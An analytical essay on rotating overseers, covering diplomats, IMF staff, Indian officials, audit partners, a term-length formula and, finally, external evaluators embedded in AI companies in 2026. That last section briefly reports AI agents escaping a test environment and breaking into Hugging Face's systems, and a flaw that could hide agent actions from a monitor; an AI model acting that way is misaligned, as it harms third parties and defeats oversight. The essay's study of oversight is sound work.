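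## Counting the loss of local knowledge: foreign-service postings

Two FDIC case managers can swap banks and still apply the same rules in the same language. A diplomat who moves from Cairo to Seoul has to learn a new language, political system and set of people, and can no longer use most of what they knew about Egypt. Foreign ministries move diplomats every few years despite this loss, so their experience ought to show how large it is.

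Most of the evidence is testimony from diplomats and their critics. The best measurements of how local ties affect officials come from a study of Indian civil servants.

### How long diplomats stay

US diplomats usually spend two or three years at a post. USAID, then the US foreign aid agency, had a similar rule of two to four years for its staff. At the most difficult posts, diplomats go without their families and generally stay for one year. The Foreign Service Journal (2007), published by the diplomats' professional association, reported that most of these positions had to be refilled every 12 months. By 2006 more than a fifth of the Foreign Service had held such a position within the past five years.

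Part of each tour goes on arriving and leaving. Suppose a diplomat needs six months to learn the job and spends the last three winding down. Some also study the language first, which the last column counts as an extra year:

| Length of tour | Productive months | Share of the tour | Share including a year of language study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 24 months | 15 | 62.5% | 42% |
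| 48 months | 39 | 81% | 65% |

These numbers are only illustrative. A newcomer does some useful work from the start, people posted for only a year probably learn faster, and an overlap with the predecessor might help.

The example also shows how much harm familiarity must do to justify an extra move. Over four years, two 24-month tours provide 30 productive months and one 48-month tour provides 39, so the extra move loses nine months of work. The longer tour has 21 productive months in its second half. If familiarity sets in only then, it would have to reduce the value of that work by about 43% (9 ÷ 21) for the move to be worthwhile. That seems a lot for routine reporting, but a biased report can be worse than none if it leads a government into a bad decision.

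Six months may also be far too short. In *Kissinger's legacy in the Foreign Service* (Washington Examiner, 2023), Michael Rubin of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that even a fluent Korean speaker can need three years to understand the family, school and personal connections behind politics in Seoul. If he is right, a diplomat on a two-year tour leaves before properly learning the job.

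### The fear of clientitis

*The State Department's Structure Puts It at Odds with the White House*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, another conservative think tank, describes clientitis (the drift towards arguing the host country's case) as a side effect of expertise. Diplomats can become so immersed in a country that they unintentionally harm American interests. Rotation can help with this, as with other forms of capture that come from familiarity.

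The paper also criticises most career diplomats for being reluctant to be tough with foreign governments because they want warm relations and agreements with them. Rotation would not change this, because each successor would want the same things from the first day.

A diplomat's closeness to local contacts is not clearly a fault. An inspector can usually insist on seeing a factory's records, but a diplomat depends on officials, politicians and journalists who are free not to talk. Building good relations with them is part of the job, so a ministry that moves a diplomat loses relationships it paid for. Davis, in *Memorandum From the Director General of the Foreign Service (Davis)*, told Secretary of State Henry Kissinger in late 1974 that a diplomat must serve his own nation's interests but "must also be a bridge, and bridges get walked on".

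Davis, who was responsible for the service's personnel, thought that diplomats accused of clientitis were sometimes guilty and sometimes only reporting unwelcome realities. Anthony Lake, a former diplomat who later became national security adviser, accepted that clientitis was a danger but warned that reflexive accusations of it could deter diplomats from giving policymakers accurate analysis. A ministry that moves people whenever their reports sound too sympathetic could remove those who understand the country best.

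A ministry could tell these cases apart by having its diplomats regularly estimate how likely the host government is to keep a promise, hold an election on time or back down in a dispute, and later checking what happened. A diplomat who doesn't know the country will make mistakes in both directions, while one with clientitis will err mostly in the host's favour, and more often as the tour goes on. A diplomat who was reporting unwelcome realities will turn out to have been right.

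### Did clientitis produce the rule?

There is little evidence that the US government adopted fixed tours to prevent clientitis. An article about USAID in The Foreign Service Journal (2016) calls the origin of the two-to-four-year rule "obscure" and says only that it had something to do with a fear of staff "going native" or losing their objectivity.

Rubin writes that diplomats once spent years or even a decade in one country, until Kissinger introduced regular rotations of two or perhaps three years to combat clientitis.

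Two memos to Kissinger from the officials who ran his personnel system don't confirm this. Davis mentions a programme of transfers to other regions, but no new limit on how long a posting could last. His successor, Laise, doesn't mention one either in her 1975 memo, *Action Memorandum From the Director General of the Foreign Service (Laise)*. She describes a system in which ambassadors and regional bureaus could veto assignments, and diplomats could negotiate their own and turn down those they didn't like. The published memo leaves out its attachments, which may have discussed the length of tours, but the main text doesn't read like an account of strict compulsory rotation.

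The State Department now warns new ambassadors about clientitis in their training. This shows that the department takes the risk seriously, but it doesn't show why the rotation rule began, and the department has other reasons for moving people.

### Kissinger's transfers

Kissinger's programme, which diplomats called GLOP, moved specialists out of the regions they knew. Davis reported in 1974 that the transfers were broadening the service's outlook, although some officers still resisted leaving a familiar environment. He was describing his own department's policy to Kissinger himself, and he gave no figures.

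The best-known targets were the Arabists, diplomats who spoke Arabic and had spent much of their careers in the Arab world. According to an opinion column in The Foreign Service Journal (2006), many of them left for better-paid work rather than spend a couple of tours elsewhere. The columnist thought the programme's only result was the loss of much of the department's knowledge of the Middle East.

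*Endangered Species*, Kramer's (1994) review of Robert Kaplan's book *The Arabists*, welcomes the departure of the State Department's veteran Arabists. They had insisted that the United States must choose between Israel and the Arab states, and some had thought Saddam Hussein a potential moderate. Under Presidents Nixon and Ford, the department replaced many of them with diplomats who were at home in both Damascus and Tel Aviv. Kramer writes that "the formula worked", because the United States stayed friends with Israel without sacrificing important interests in the Arab world.

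The two writers agree that many experienced specialists left, but disagree about whether their knowledge was worth keeping. Neither counts the departures or compares the veterans' reports with their replacements' reports. Kramer's evidence is the success of American policy, which had many causes besides the choice of diplomats. He doesn't name Kissinger's programme, so it is unclear how much of the change he would credit to it.

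Individual cases don't settle the dispute either. April Glaspie, one of the last veteran Arabists, was ambassador to Iraq in 1990. A week before Iraq invaded Kuwait, she told Saddam Hussein that the United States had "no opinion" on their border dispute. Kaplan blames her faith in a friendly policy towards Iraq, while other Arabists say the policy came from the White House. If they are right, a newcomer would probably have given Saddam the same message. Long immersion in the Arab world evidently did not turn Hume Horan, another Arabist, against Israel. His Arabic was reportedly the best of his generation, and as ambassador to Sudan he used his skills to help arrange the 1984 airlift of Ethiopian Jews to Israel.

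Some Arabists also held their views before they took up a post. Several of the first Arabists were sons of American missionaries in Lebanon who had grown up with Arabic, and Kramer says they brought their fathers' convictions into the State Department. A tenure cap would do little about sympathies held since childhood. The department would have to consider those sympathies when it recruits diplomats or assigns them to posts.

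Kramer adds that the Arabists could acquire their skills only through long isolation from American life. A ministry can reduce that isolation by bringing specialists home between postings in their region, and they will still speak Arabic after two years away. Davis wanted to keep about 10% of officers in work outside the State Department and the Foreign Service, including up to 50 a year with state and local governments.

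The loss of local knowledge also depends on where the diplomat goes next. A diplomat who moves from Cairo to Amman loses contacts but keeps the language and much of the regional history, while one who moves to Santiago loses nearly everything. The 2016 article criticizes USAID careers that run from Moldova to Sri Lanka, Rwanda and Nicaragua in 15 years. That averages almost four years per country, which is long by the agency's standards. Much of the loss therefore comes from choosing four countries with so little in common.

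Moving diplomats within a region breaks their ties to one government and loses much less local knowledge than moving them to another region. Kissinger would have objected that a diplomat who has grown sympathetic to Arab governments in general will remain so in Amman. The greater loss of knowledge from a move to another region is justified only if the ministry believes the bias covers the whole region.

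### Who remembers when the diplomats leave

Embassies and aid missions keep some knowledge through employees they hire locally. In 2015, USAID had about 9,500 staff in its overseas missions and regional offices, about 40% of them local. The agency argued that these employees provided its institutional memory, since they spoke the language and knew who the important people were.

The 2016 article suggests that local employees probably did not share what they knew. In a poor country, a job with USAID was too valuable to risk by telling an American supervisor that a project would fail or that a partner was a charlatan. The supervisor would also leave in a couple of years, and the new initiatives would end then, so local employees had good reason to keep quiet and do as they were told. This is one writer's account, not a survey. But if it is right, rotation makes the people who stay less willing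 to speak, as well as removing what the departing American knew.

Frequent moves can also leave newcomers dependent on a few informants. Rubin says that diplomats who lack local knowledge rely too much on contacts handed down by their predecessors. If those contacts are close to the government, each new diplomat inherits the same slanted view despite the rotation.

Longer tours would not solve all of this, because someone who sees the country only with visiting delegations will learn little in four years. Security rules and paperwork kept many USAID staff in the office, and the easiest way for a mid-level officer to see a project was to join a delegation. The article describes a convoy of guests arriving at a water project to find 60 villagers sitting in a circle under a tree, beside a sign thanking USAID.

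One-year posts leave the least time for learning. In the table above, a 12-month tour leaves three productive months, and only seven and a half even if the diplomat halves the time spent settling in and winding down. The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan required many such tours, and the State Department struggled to find volunteers. It proposed what amounted to automatic promotion for everyone who served in either country. The diplomats' association refused, agreeing only that promotion boards should credit good performance there. Its objection was sensible, since an automatic reward would have encouraged people to complete the 12 months whether or not they achieved anything. The journal's account describes the difficulty of filling these posts but does not measure how the turnover affected the work.

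### Turnover at the International Monetary Fund

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) has a similar problem, although it does not aim to move people quickly. It lends to governments and reviews their economic policies, so its staff resemble inspectors more than diplomats do. The IMF intended mission chiefs, who lead its country teams, to stay for three years on average, but their tenure has generally been shorter.

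In 2022 the IMF Independent Evaluation Office examined the Fund's work with small developing states. Officials in those states praised the staff's analysis and advice, but many were concerned about the short tenures of mission chiefs and their teams, and about gaps between chiefs. The IMF spent an average of $1.2 million on each state in the 2020 financial year, only somewhat less than on a standard case elsewhere, so underfunding is unlikely to be the main cause of these problems.

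These complaints are harder to interpret because they come from the governments under review. A finance ministry suffers when it has to explain its economy to a new team every year or two, but it may also miss a mission chief who had become sympathetic. The IMF's figures measure tenure but not whether teams that stay longer give better or more lenient advice.

The IMF's experience shows that a tenure cap can be the wrong rule. If staff already leave their posts through promotion or resignation before they know the country, nobody reaches the cap and it has no effect. The organisation would do better to require a minimum stay.

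### Indian officials in their home states

Most long-serving diplomats have both local knowledge and local ties, so it is hard to tell which matters more. A study in India compared officials who had a great deal of both with colleagues who had less.

The Indian Administrative Service has nearly 4,000 officials, recruited nationally, who head government departments in Delhi and in the states. Those who work in their home state start out with a better understanding of the place, but they also have more friends and relatives there who may want favours.

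Xu, Bertrand and Burgess (2023), in *Organization of the state*, linked a survey on the performance of 1,471 of these officials to their personnel records from 1975 to 2005. They used differences in home postings that came from the service's allocation rule rather than the officials' choices.

Officials posted to their home states were rated less effective and were more likely to face suspension. The harm outweighed any benefit from their local knowledge. The effect came mainly from more corrupt states and from groups of recruits that included more officials from the state. This suggests that home ties do the most damage where corrupt arrangements already exist and officials have colleagues to join them with.

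*Why home bias can decrease civil service performance*, the researchers' own summary on VoxEU, gives two ways closeness could cause harm. It may make collusion easier, and the central government has more trouble checking officials who know much more about a place than it does. The second point applies to any overseer with rare expertise. For example, if nobody at headquarters understands Yemen, nobody there can tell when the embassy's account of the country has become too generous.

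The study supports a rule against sending people to places where they already have strong ties. It gives much less support to a tenure cap, because it did not test whether officials got worse the longer they stayed. A diplomat in her fourth year abroad has friends there, but rarely parents, property or former classmates. Indian officials also run departments and can hand out favours directly, while a diplomat mostly reports and persuades. The two measures are also limited, because the survey recorded other people's opinions and a government can suspend an official for defying a powerful politician as well as for misconduct.

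### Sharing hardship and building careers

Defenders of rotation can reply that it is also meant to share out service in places where few people want to live, as well as to prevent clientitis. In 2006, 64% of overseas Foreign Service positions were at hardship posts, and about half of those carried a pay supplement of at least 15%. If diplomats in comfortable capitals could stay as long as they liked, the same colleagues would have to fill the hardship posts again and again.

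The State Department's 2006 reforms were openly about this. Under the new rules:

- Diplomats could no longer extend their tours, except at the harder hardship posts.
- Those without recent hardship service had to apply for three of the harder posts and accept one if the department selected them.
- The department filled all the posts without families before it made any other assignments.

A rule designed to prevent clientitis would not need to let people stay longer in a dangerous capital than in a pleasant one, since they can grow fond of their hosts in either. The ban on extensions sacrificed local knowledge at the comfortable posts in order to staff the others. That may well have been justified, but evidence about clientitis doesn't help show whether it was. Some diplomats questioned whether a post such as Bangui, in the Central African Republic, was really more important to the United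 States than Beijing.

Rotation also gives people the range of experience they need for senior jobs. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2007), the department's new career programme would give diplomats broader experience of regions and types of work than many had before. An ambassador who has served on three continents may be better at judging when a local dispute matters to the rest of the world. This is plausible, but it again rests on the judgment of people who have done the work.

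A foreign service can gain breadth without moving everyone equally often. Laise thought the State Department was becoming narrower, and wanted more mobility and "breadth of vision". But she also argued that it needed both "mobile people and continuity people", and proposed drawing on the civil service, whose staff work only at home, as well as on the Foreign Service. A specialist in Washington can remember a country's last ten years while the diplomats posted there come and go, and has fewer chances than they do to grow close to its government.

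The 2006 columnist wanted some diplomats to specialise in one region for life, noting that the US Army expects to take 20 years to produce a general. The department would have to protect their careers even if their region later mattered less than expected. Otherwise ambitious diplomats will avoid specialising, and the service will lose its local knowledge whatever its rule on tours.

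## Setting the interval, handing over and checking the result

When a foreign ministry shortens its tours to limit the harm that familiarity can do, it has to carry out more handovers. Every rotation rule involves this trade-off. A rule-writer who can roughly estimate the losses from handovers and from familiarity can calculate which term length minimizes their total.

### Calculating the term

The harm from handovers and the harm from familiarity can both be measured in missed problems. Suppose each handover leads to K missed problems, because the newcomer doesn't yet know where to look. Suppose also that familiarity makes an overseer miss c more problems a year for each year she has been in the post, so that after three years she misses 3c more a year than she did at the start.

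Over a term of T years, the handover costs K/T a year. The cost of familiarity climbs steadily from zero to cT, so it averages cT/2. The average yearly loss is therefore

K/T + cT/2.

A longer term reduces the handover cost and increases the cost of familiarity. The total is lowest where the two are equal, which gives

T = √(2K/c).

With the invented values K = 4 and c = 0.5, the best term is √16 = 4 years:

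| Term | Yearly loss from handovers | Yearly loss from familiarity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 4 years | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 years | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

Doubling or halving the best term raises the cost by only 25%, whatever the values of K and c. In this example, a five-year term costs 2.5% more than a four-year one, so the choice between them isn't worth a long argument.

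If shadowing halves K to 2, the best term falls to about 2.8 years and the loss to about 1.4. Better handovers therefore justify shorter terms, because less is lost at each one.

If c is zero, the agency should never rotate, because each extra year does no harm and spreads the cost of the last handover over a longer period. The flat results for US audit partners seem to fit this case, at least for the five years the law allows.

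At the other extreme, a newcomer may do better from the first day. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) found that, after allowing for differences in strictness, a new restaurant inspector in Florida reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, probably by paying closer attention. A restaurant kitchen is probably also much quicker to learn than a bank. When newcomers do better from the start, K is zero or less, and the agency should change inspectors as often as travel and staffing allow.

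### What the formula leaves out

Harm may not build up evenly. If familiarity did no harm for three years and the harm then grew at the rate used in the example, the best term would be √(16 + 9) = 5 years.

Harm may also level off. In a study described by CPA Practice Advisor (2018), Singer and Zhang found that errors in company accounts lasted about 2% longer for each year the audit firm had served, up to ten years, with no clear link after that. If the harm in the example stopped growing after three years, a permanent overseer would miss 1.5 extra problems a year, and rotation would lead to more missed problems than that, whatever the term.

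A single term also won't suit every site. With K still at 4, the best term is two years where c is 2 and eight years where c is 0.125. A four-year term at both sites would cost 25% more than the best term at each.

K also varies. *Mandatory Partner Rotation and Audit Quality*, which used the records of one large international audit firm, found that forced changes of lead partner raised audit quality in the year of the change in the firm's larger US offices but lowered it in the smaller ones. Quality also rose when the new partner had expertise in the client's industry. An office with few qualified successors may therefore need a longer term, or help from elsewhere.

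The formula counts every missed problem equally, although missing a bank's insolvency is far worse than missing a late form. An agency can correct for this by weighting each problem by the damage it would do. If captured overseers mostly overlook serious problems, the weighted c will be higher and the best term shorter.

Deterrence, the extra care an overseer takes because a successor will read her files, is also missing. Lennox, Wu and Zhang studied 6,341 annual audits in China from 2006 to 2010. According to CUHK Business School in Hong Kong, they found that partners were more likely to demand corrections to a client's accounts in the year before a compulsory rotation. They suggest that partners were cleaning up the accounts before a colleague saw them. Such a clean-up happens once per term, so it offsets part of K and makes a shorter term more attractive.

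### Choosing the successor

Most rotation rules specify when an overseer must leave but not who takes over. For *Managing the Auditor-Client Relationship Through Partner Rotations* (2020), Dodgson, Agoglia and colleagues interviewed 20 US audit partners and found that firms typically don't choose successors at random. An earlier summary of the interviews, *Managing the Auditor-Client Relationship Through Audit Partner Transitions*, lists client pressure among the factors firms consider when planning a rotation.

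In China, the outgoing audit partner often chooses the successor. Partners said so in interviews for *The Effect of Previous Working Relationship between Rotating Partners on Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation* (Zhang, Xu and Li, 2017), which reports that this usually happens in private to avoid penalties from regulators. Chinese audit firms tend to pay partners according to the clients they bring in, so a partner who has to give up a client wants a successor who will give it back.

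The safest arrangement is for someone outside the office to draw the successor by lot from a list of qualified people. This prevents both the overseen party and the outgoing overseer from choosing a friend, just as random assignment prevented polluting plants in Gujarat from choosing their auditors. The expertise required to be on the list has to be strict, since an unqualified successor could do more harm than a friendly one.

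Where two people share responsibility for a site, replacing them at different times is usually better. Chang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Staggered and Simultaneous Audit Partner Rotations on Audit Quality*, studied audits signed by two partners. Quality was consistently higher when the partners changed in different years, and most of the difference appeared in the first year after a change. Replacing both at once reduced quality less if a newcomer knew the industry. As in the US data, some of the gap may come from audits that were already in trouble. With four-year terms, an agency could replace one of the pair every two years.

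### Passing on knowledge without the verdicts

A new overseer who shadows their predecessor can learn about the site but also pick up the predecessor's opinions, for example that the managers are decent people or that an old problem isn't worth reopening.

In the example, halving K saves half a missed problem a year at a four-year term. But if each successor also takes on a fifth of her predecessor's final leniency, she starts by missing 0.5 more problems a year than a true newcomer would. By the end of her term she misses 2.5 more, and she passes on a fifth of that, or 0.5 again. The extra 0.5 a year cancels the whole saving from the better handover.

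Studies of Chinese auditors disagree about how serious this danger is. Zhang and colleagues examined 454 mandatory rotations of audit partners between 2003 and 2009. In 318 of them, the outgoing and incoming partners had previously signed an audit report together. Audit quality, measured by unusual accruals and one-off items in the accounts, improved after the other rotations, but much less, and in some tests not at all, after these 318.

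CUHK Business School's *Does Guanxi Among Auditors Defeat the Purpose of Auditor Rotation?* describes a study by Wu, Pittman and Wang of 4,257 pairs of outgoing and incoming auditors from 2003 to 2015. They found no evidence that close connections harmed audits. Successors who had worked with their predecessors were more likely to issue a modified opinion, which warns readers of a problem with the accounts. Wu argues that trust between the two helps them pass on knowledge that is hard to write down.

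Firms tended to give connected successors the more complicated clients, which may need more warnings anyway. But that complexity could also make the clients' accruals look worse, so the pattern doesn't show which study is right. A previous working relationship is also only a rough guide to what one partner tells another during a handover.

An agency can try to keep the outgoing overseer's knowledge while limiting their influence on the successor by changing the order of the handover. The successor could first examine the raw evidence alone and list the risks that worry her most. She would then meet her predecessor, who would explain where things are, what the overseen party has promised and which explanations it has given before. If she later drops a concern from her list, she should record why.

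The outgoing overseer's notes should separate facts from opinions. The most useful page may be a list of decisions that could easily have gone the other way, with the evidence for each.

### How long the overseer must stay away

If the cooling-off period is much shorter than the tenure cap, the successor may simply fill in until the predecessor returns. China lets an audit partner serve five years and return after two. Of the 454 partners whom Zhang and colleagues followed, 210 were back in the third year. The return rate was 53% when the partner and successor had signed a report together before, and 31% when they had not.

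*Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation*, another study of China, found that partners who came back treated their former clients more favourably, judging by how often they issued modified opinions. The medical-device inspectors, by contrast, did well when they returned to a plant after a colleague had inspected it, perhaps because they had no fees to win back.

What the overseer does while away also matters. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do different cooling-off modes affect audit quality?*, compared "substantive" and "non-substantive" cooling-off by audit partners, presumably meaning whether the partner was really absent or only nominally so. Audits were better after the partner's return than before the rotation if the cooling-off had been substantive, and worse if it hadn't. Longer absences were also associated with better audits in the first year back.

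After the agreed handover, the rule should ban the departing overseer from all work on the overseen party, including informal advice, until the cooling-off period ends. Making that period at least as long as the tenure cap lets the successor serve a full term before the predecessor can return. In the UK, partners who lead the audits of listed companies serve for five years and then stay off the audit for five, according to *Rotation of audit partners and staff* (2017, updated 2025), guidance from ICAEW, an accountants' professional body.

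### Signs that a rule is failing

The UK lets a company's audit committee keep the lead partner for up to two extra years if this is necessary to safeguard audit quality, for example because senior managers have changed unexpectedly. Shareholders must be told the reasons in each extra year. The exception is sensible, but most companies could find such a reason. An agency should count the terms that run past the cap and check whether the same managers keep asking for extensions.

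Powerful people can easily bend a rule about postings. *Improving Police Performance in Rajasthan, India* (Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2021) describes a randomised trial of the opposite of rotation, a two-year freeze on police transfers with exceptions only for well-documented misconduct. By the end, 21% of staff had still left the stations under the freeze, compared with 32% at ordinary stations. Politicians and officers themselves had pressed for transfers. The researchers found the departures by comparing staff lists from before and after, which any agency can do.

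Surprise visits are a better check than records kept by the people who have to comply. The same trial required some stations to rotate constables between duties. Of these stations, 91% could show surveyors a duty roster, but their constables changed duties no faster than constables elsewhere. Civilian observers were also meant to sit in some stations at posted times. Surveyors found them there on only about 10% of visits, though the attendance books were usually full.

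An overseer who has been rotated out may still be in charge. Audit partners told Zhang and colleagues that outgoing partners commonly took part in their successors' audits, and sometimes kept doing the work while the successor signed. An extreme case came to light in 2010 at Shanghai Aijian, a company involved in a fraud of 1.7 billion yuan between 1998 and 2002. Investigators found that the two accountants who signed its audit reports had taken no part in the audits and had only signed what previous auditors prepared. The accountants weren't evading China's rotation rule, which took effect later, in 2004, but the case shows that a new signature doesn't prove that a new person did the work. Warning signs include a successor who records few hours in her first year and a predecessor who still attends meetings with the overseen party.

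One mild successor is weak evidence that an agency's successors are being chosen for leniency, so the agency should compare everyone it chose with everyone it could have chosen. Wu and colleagues compared 4,257 actual pairs of outgoing and incoming partners with 53,046 possible pairs, and found that firms favoured candidates who had worked with the outgoing partner. An agency could do the same with each candidate's strictness at earlier sites. If the chosen successors are consistently milder than the other candidates, somebody is probably selecting for leniency.

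**Slack work in the last year.** *Mandatory Audit Firm and Audit Partner Rotation* sets out critics' objection that a departing auditor has no reappointment to work for. The experiment with professional auditors found that effort declined, while the Chinese partners seem to have become stricter. The difference may depend on what the overseer expects to happen to her files. A drop in hours is weak evidence of slacking, since shadowing can also cause it. A cluster of missed problems that arose in the final year is a clearer sign. The agency can discourage slacking by telling every overseer in advance that someone will recheck a sample of her last year's work.

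### Testing the rule

An agency that introduces rotation usually can't move every overseer at once, so it can draw lots to decide who moves first. It can then use the sites still waiting for a new overseer to see what would have happened without rotation. Banerjee and colleagues grouped 162 police stations by district, crime level and whether they were urban or rural, then randomly assigned the stations to different reforms so that no reform went mainly to easier stations.

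The agency must then compare sites by the group the draw assigned them to, even if some of them disobeyed. If it moves those sites to the other group, it brings back the differences that the draw removed, because managers who evade a rule probably differ from those who follow it.

Partial obedience also makes a real effect hard to detect. Of every 100 staff, the freeze in Rajasthan kept in place only about 11 who would otherwise have moved. If staying had made an officer 20 percentage points more likely to register a crime, the station's average would have risen by only about two points. The trial estimated that the freeze lowered the average by about five points, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. It therefore shows that the freeze was a weak policy, but gives little evidence on whether longer postings make better police officers.

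**Comparing what successors find.** A second person will often find something new, even if the original overseer was honest and careful. The agency should therefore also send reviewers to a random sample of the sites that haven't rotated, and give them the same amount of time as the new overseers. Rotation has helped if the new overseers find more old problems than the reviewers do.

For the Rajasthan trial, retired senior officers graded 982 randomly chosen case files on how carefully the police had collected evidence and prepared documents. A test of rotation could use the same method, with names and dates removed so that the graders can't tell how long the overseer had been in the post. Two people should grade some of the files independently, to show how much the grades depend on the grader. This method assesses only what an overseer wrote down, so it can't detect omissions such as a room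 she never entered.

**Planting known errors.** Surveyors in Rajasthan posed as victims of petty crimes, such as the theft of a mobile phone, and tried to report them. They revealed who they were before the police could register a false case. At first, the police agreed to register about half of the reports. At stations the surveyors had already visited five times, the rate was close to 75%, even though the researchers had promised not to share the results with the officers' superiors.

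Measuring the police evidently changed how they behaved. An agency that plants errors should plant the same number at rotated and unrotated sites, or it may credit rotation with an improvement that came from the test. It should also vary the errors, and have someone ready to remove any that could cause harm if the overseer misses them. Rajasthan's surveyors used randomly chosen stories, never tried the same station twice, and noted whether the police seemed suspicious. They thought suspicion was likely in 3% of visits and possible in another 15%.

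### How many planted errors a test needs

Suppose overseers now catch 60% of planted errors, and the agency wants to know whether rotation raises this to 75%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference that is only chance, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The usual formula for the number of errors in each group is

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

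where p₁ and p₂ are the two detection rates and 7.84 reflects the chosen risks. This gives

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.1875) / 0.0225 ≈ 149,

or about 300 planted errors in total.

That assumes each error goes to a different overseer. Giving several errors to one overseer provides less information, because a careful overseer will tend to catch all of them. If each overseer gets m errors, the agency should multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r measures how similar one overseer's results are to each other. With five errors each and an assumed r of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.4, so each group needs about 209 errors and 42 overseers.

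Disobedience raises the required number of planted errors much faster. If only half of the overseers assigned to rotate do so, the expected rise shrinks from 15 points to 7.5, and each group needs about 640 errors before allowing for repeated tests of the same person. Enforcing the rotation would probably take less work than planting four times as many errors.

An agency with a dozen overseers can't run this test alone. It could pool its results with similar agencies or collect them over several rounds of rotation, and should meanwhile treat its chosen term as a guess.

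The same planted errors can help to estimate K and c. Suppose each overseer faces about 40 real problems a year and misses an extra 10% of them in the first year because she is new. K is then about 4. If familiarity afterwards lowers her detection rate by 1.25 percentage points a year, c is 0.5, as in the example. A drop that small is very hard to measure. Detecting even the five-point fall it would produce over four years, say from 70% to 65%, would take almost 1,400 errors in each group. But the choice of term doesn't need much precision, because an estimate of c that is four times too high halves the term and raises the loss by only a quarter.

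## Rotating the evaluators who work inside AI companies

Nobody can yet estimate how much is lost when one evaluator inside an AI company hands over to another, or how much harm familiarity does. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models, made the first assessment from inside an AI company in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic, the developer of Claude. By late November, several organisations had sent evaluators into Anthropic or OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, or had agreed to do so.

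Most of these evaluators have had little time to form attachments to people at the company they assess. The published terms suggest that the more immediate danger is evaluators softening their findings to keep the access the company gives them.

### The arrangements of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated together, and OpenAI let their team work on site for six days over three visits.

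METR and Redwood also ran a pilot review of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each organisation sent one researcher, and the review ran from 21 July to 11 August. The researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions from the monitoring system.

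In September the chief executives of both companies promised evaluators nearly the same access as employees. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had given such access to six METR staff. They have company hardware, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three levels. Evaluators at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish.

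OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The newsletter thezvi quotes the terms at length. These are the arrangements with the clearest published limits:

| Evaluator and company | People and length | What the evaluator can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | One person each, three weeks | A broad summary, without independently disclosing what OpenAI redacted |
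| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, after a promise of "ongoing access" | Its own assessments, with narrow redactions that it can describe and dispute |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six people, four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI can redact confidential evidence but not findings that are merely unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed in November | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

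METR's new work at OpenAI covers misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for its results. OpenAI acknowledged that this was narrower than the survey METR had proposed. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that these findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Goodfire's job is closer to consulting than to oversight.

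OpenAI controls whom many of these evaluators can talk to. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's team can speak only to staff OpenAI has authorised, although the team can suggest names. If other OpenAI staff approach the team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In the same report, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

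The evaluators have different sources of funding. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work Faculty leads. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funds. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

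None of the published terms includes a tenure cap or a cooling-off period, though the contracts may contain unannounced terms. At OpenAI, a cap measured in years would have no effect on engagements that last weeks or months.

A cap that counted only time on site would also miss much of METR's history with Anthropic. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published seven reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, risk reports and monitoring. Two of them examined the section on the risks of automating AI research in successive editions of Anthropic's risk report, so a reviewer who worked on both would have had earlier judgments to defend. METR could avoid this by giving each edition to a different reviewer, without moving anyone in or out of Anthropic's offices.

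### How far evaluators resemble bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR's team to the inspectors that regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Both groups work among the people they assess, follow changes as they happen and can ask about something odd on the same day.

Evaluators who work inside AI companies can also become too familiar with the staff. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on making AI systems behave as intended. This should help METR learn about problems that nobody has written down, but it may also lead the team to start thinking like Anthropic's employees.

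Some evaluators will already have those ties when they arrive, and a tenure cap would not help with a friendship that began at a previous job. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that few people have the relevant expertise, so excluding everyone with a past connection to a leading AI company would be impractical. They recommend disclosing and managing such connections.

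The comparison is weaker on legal powers. A bank regulator can take enforcement action, and the bank can't refuse to admit its examiners. METR can publish what it finds, but it was there at Anthropic's invitation, and if Anthropic withdrew that invitation, METR would have no regulatory power to insist on staying.

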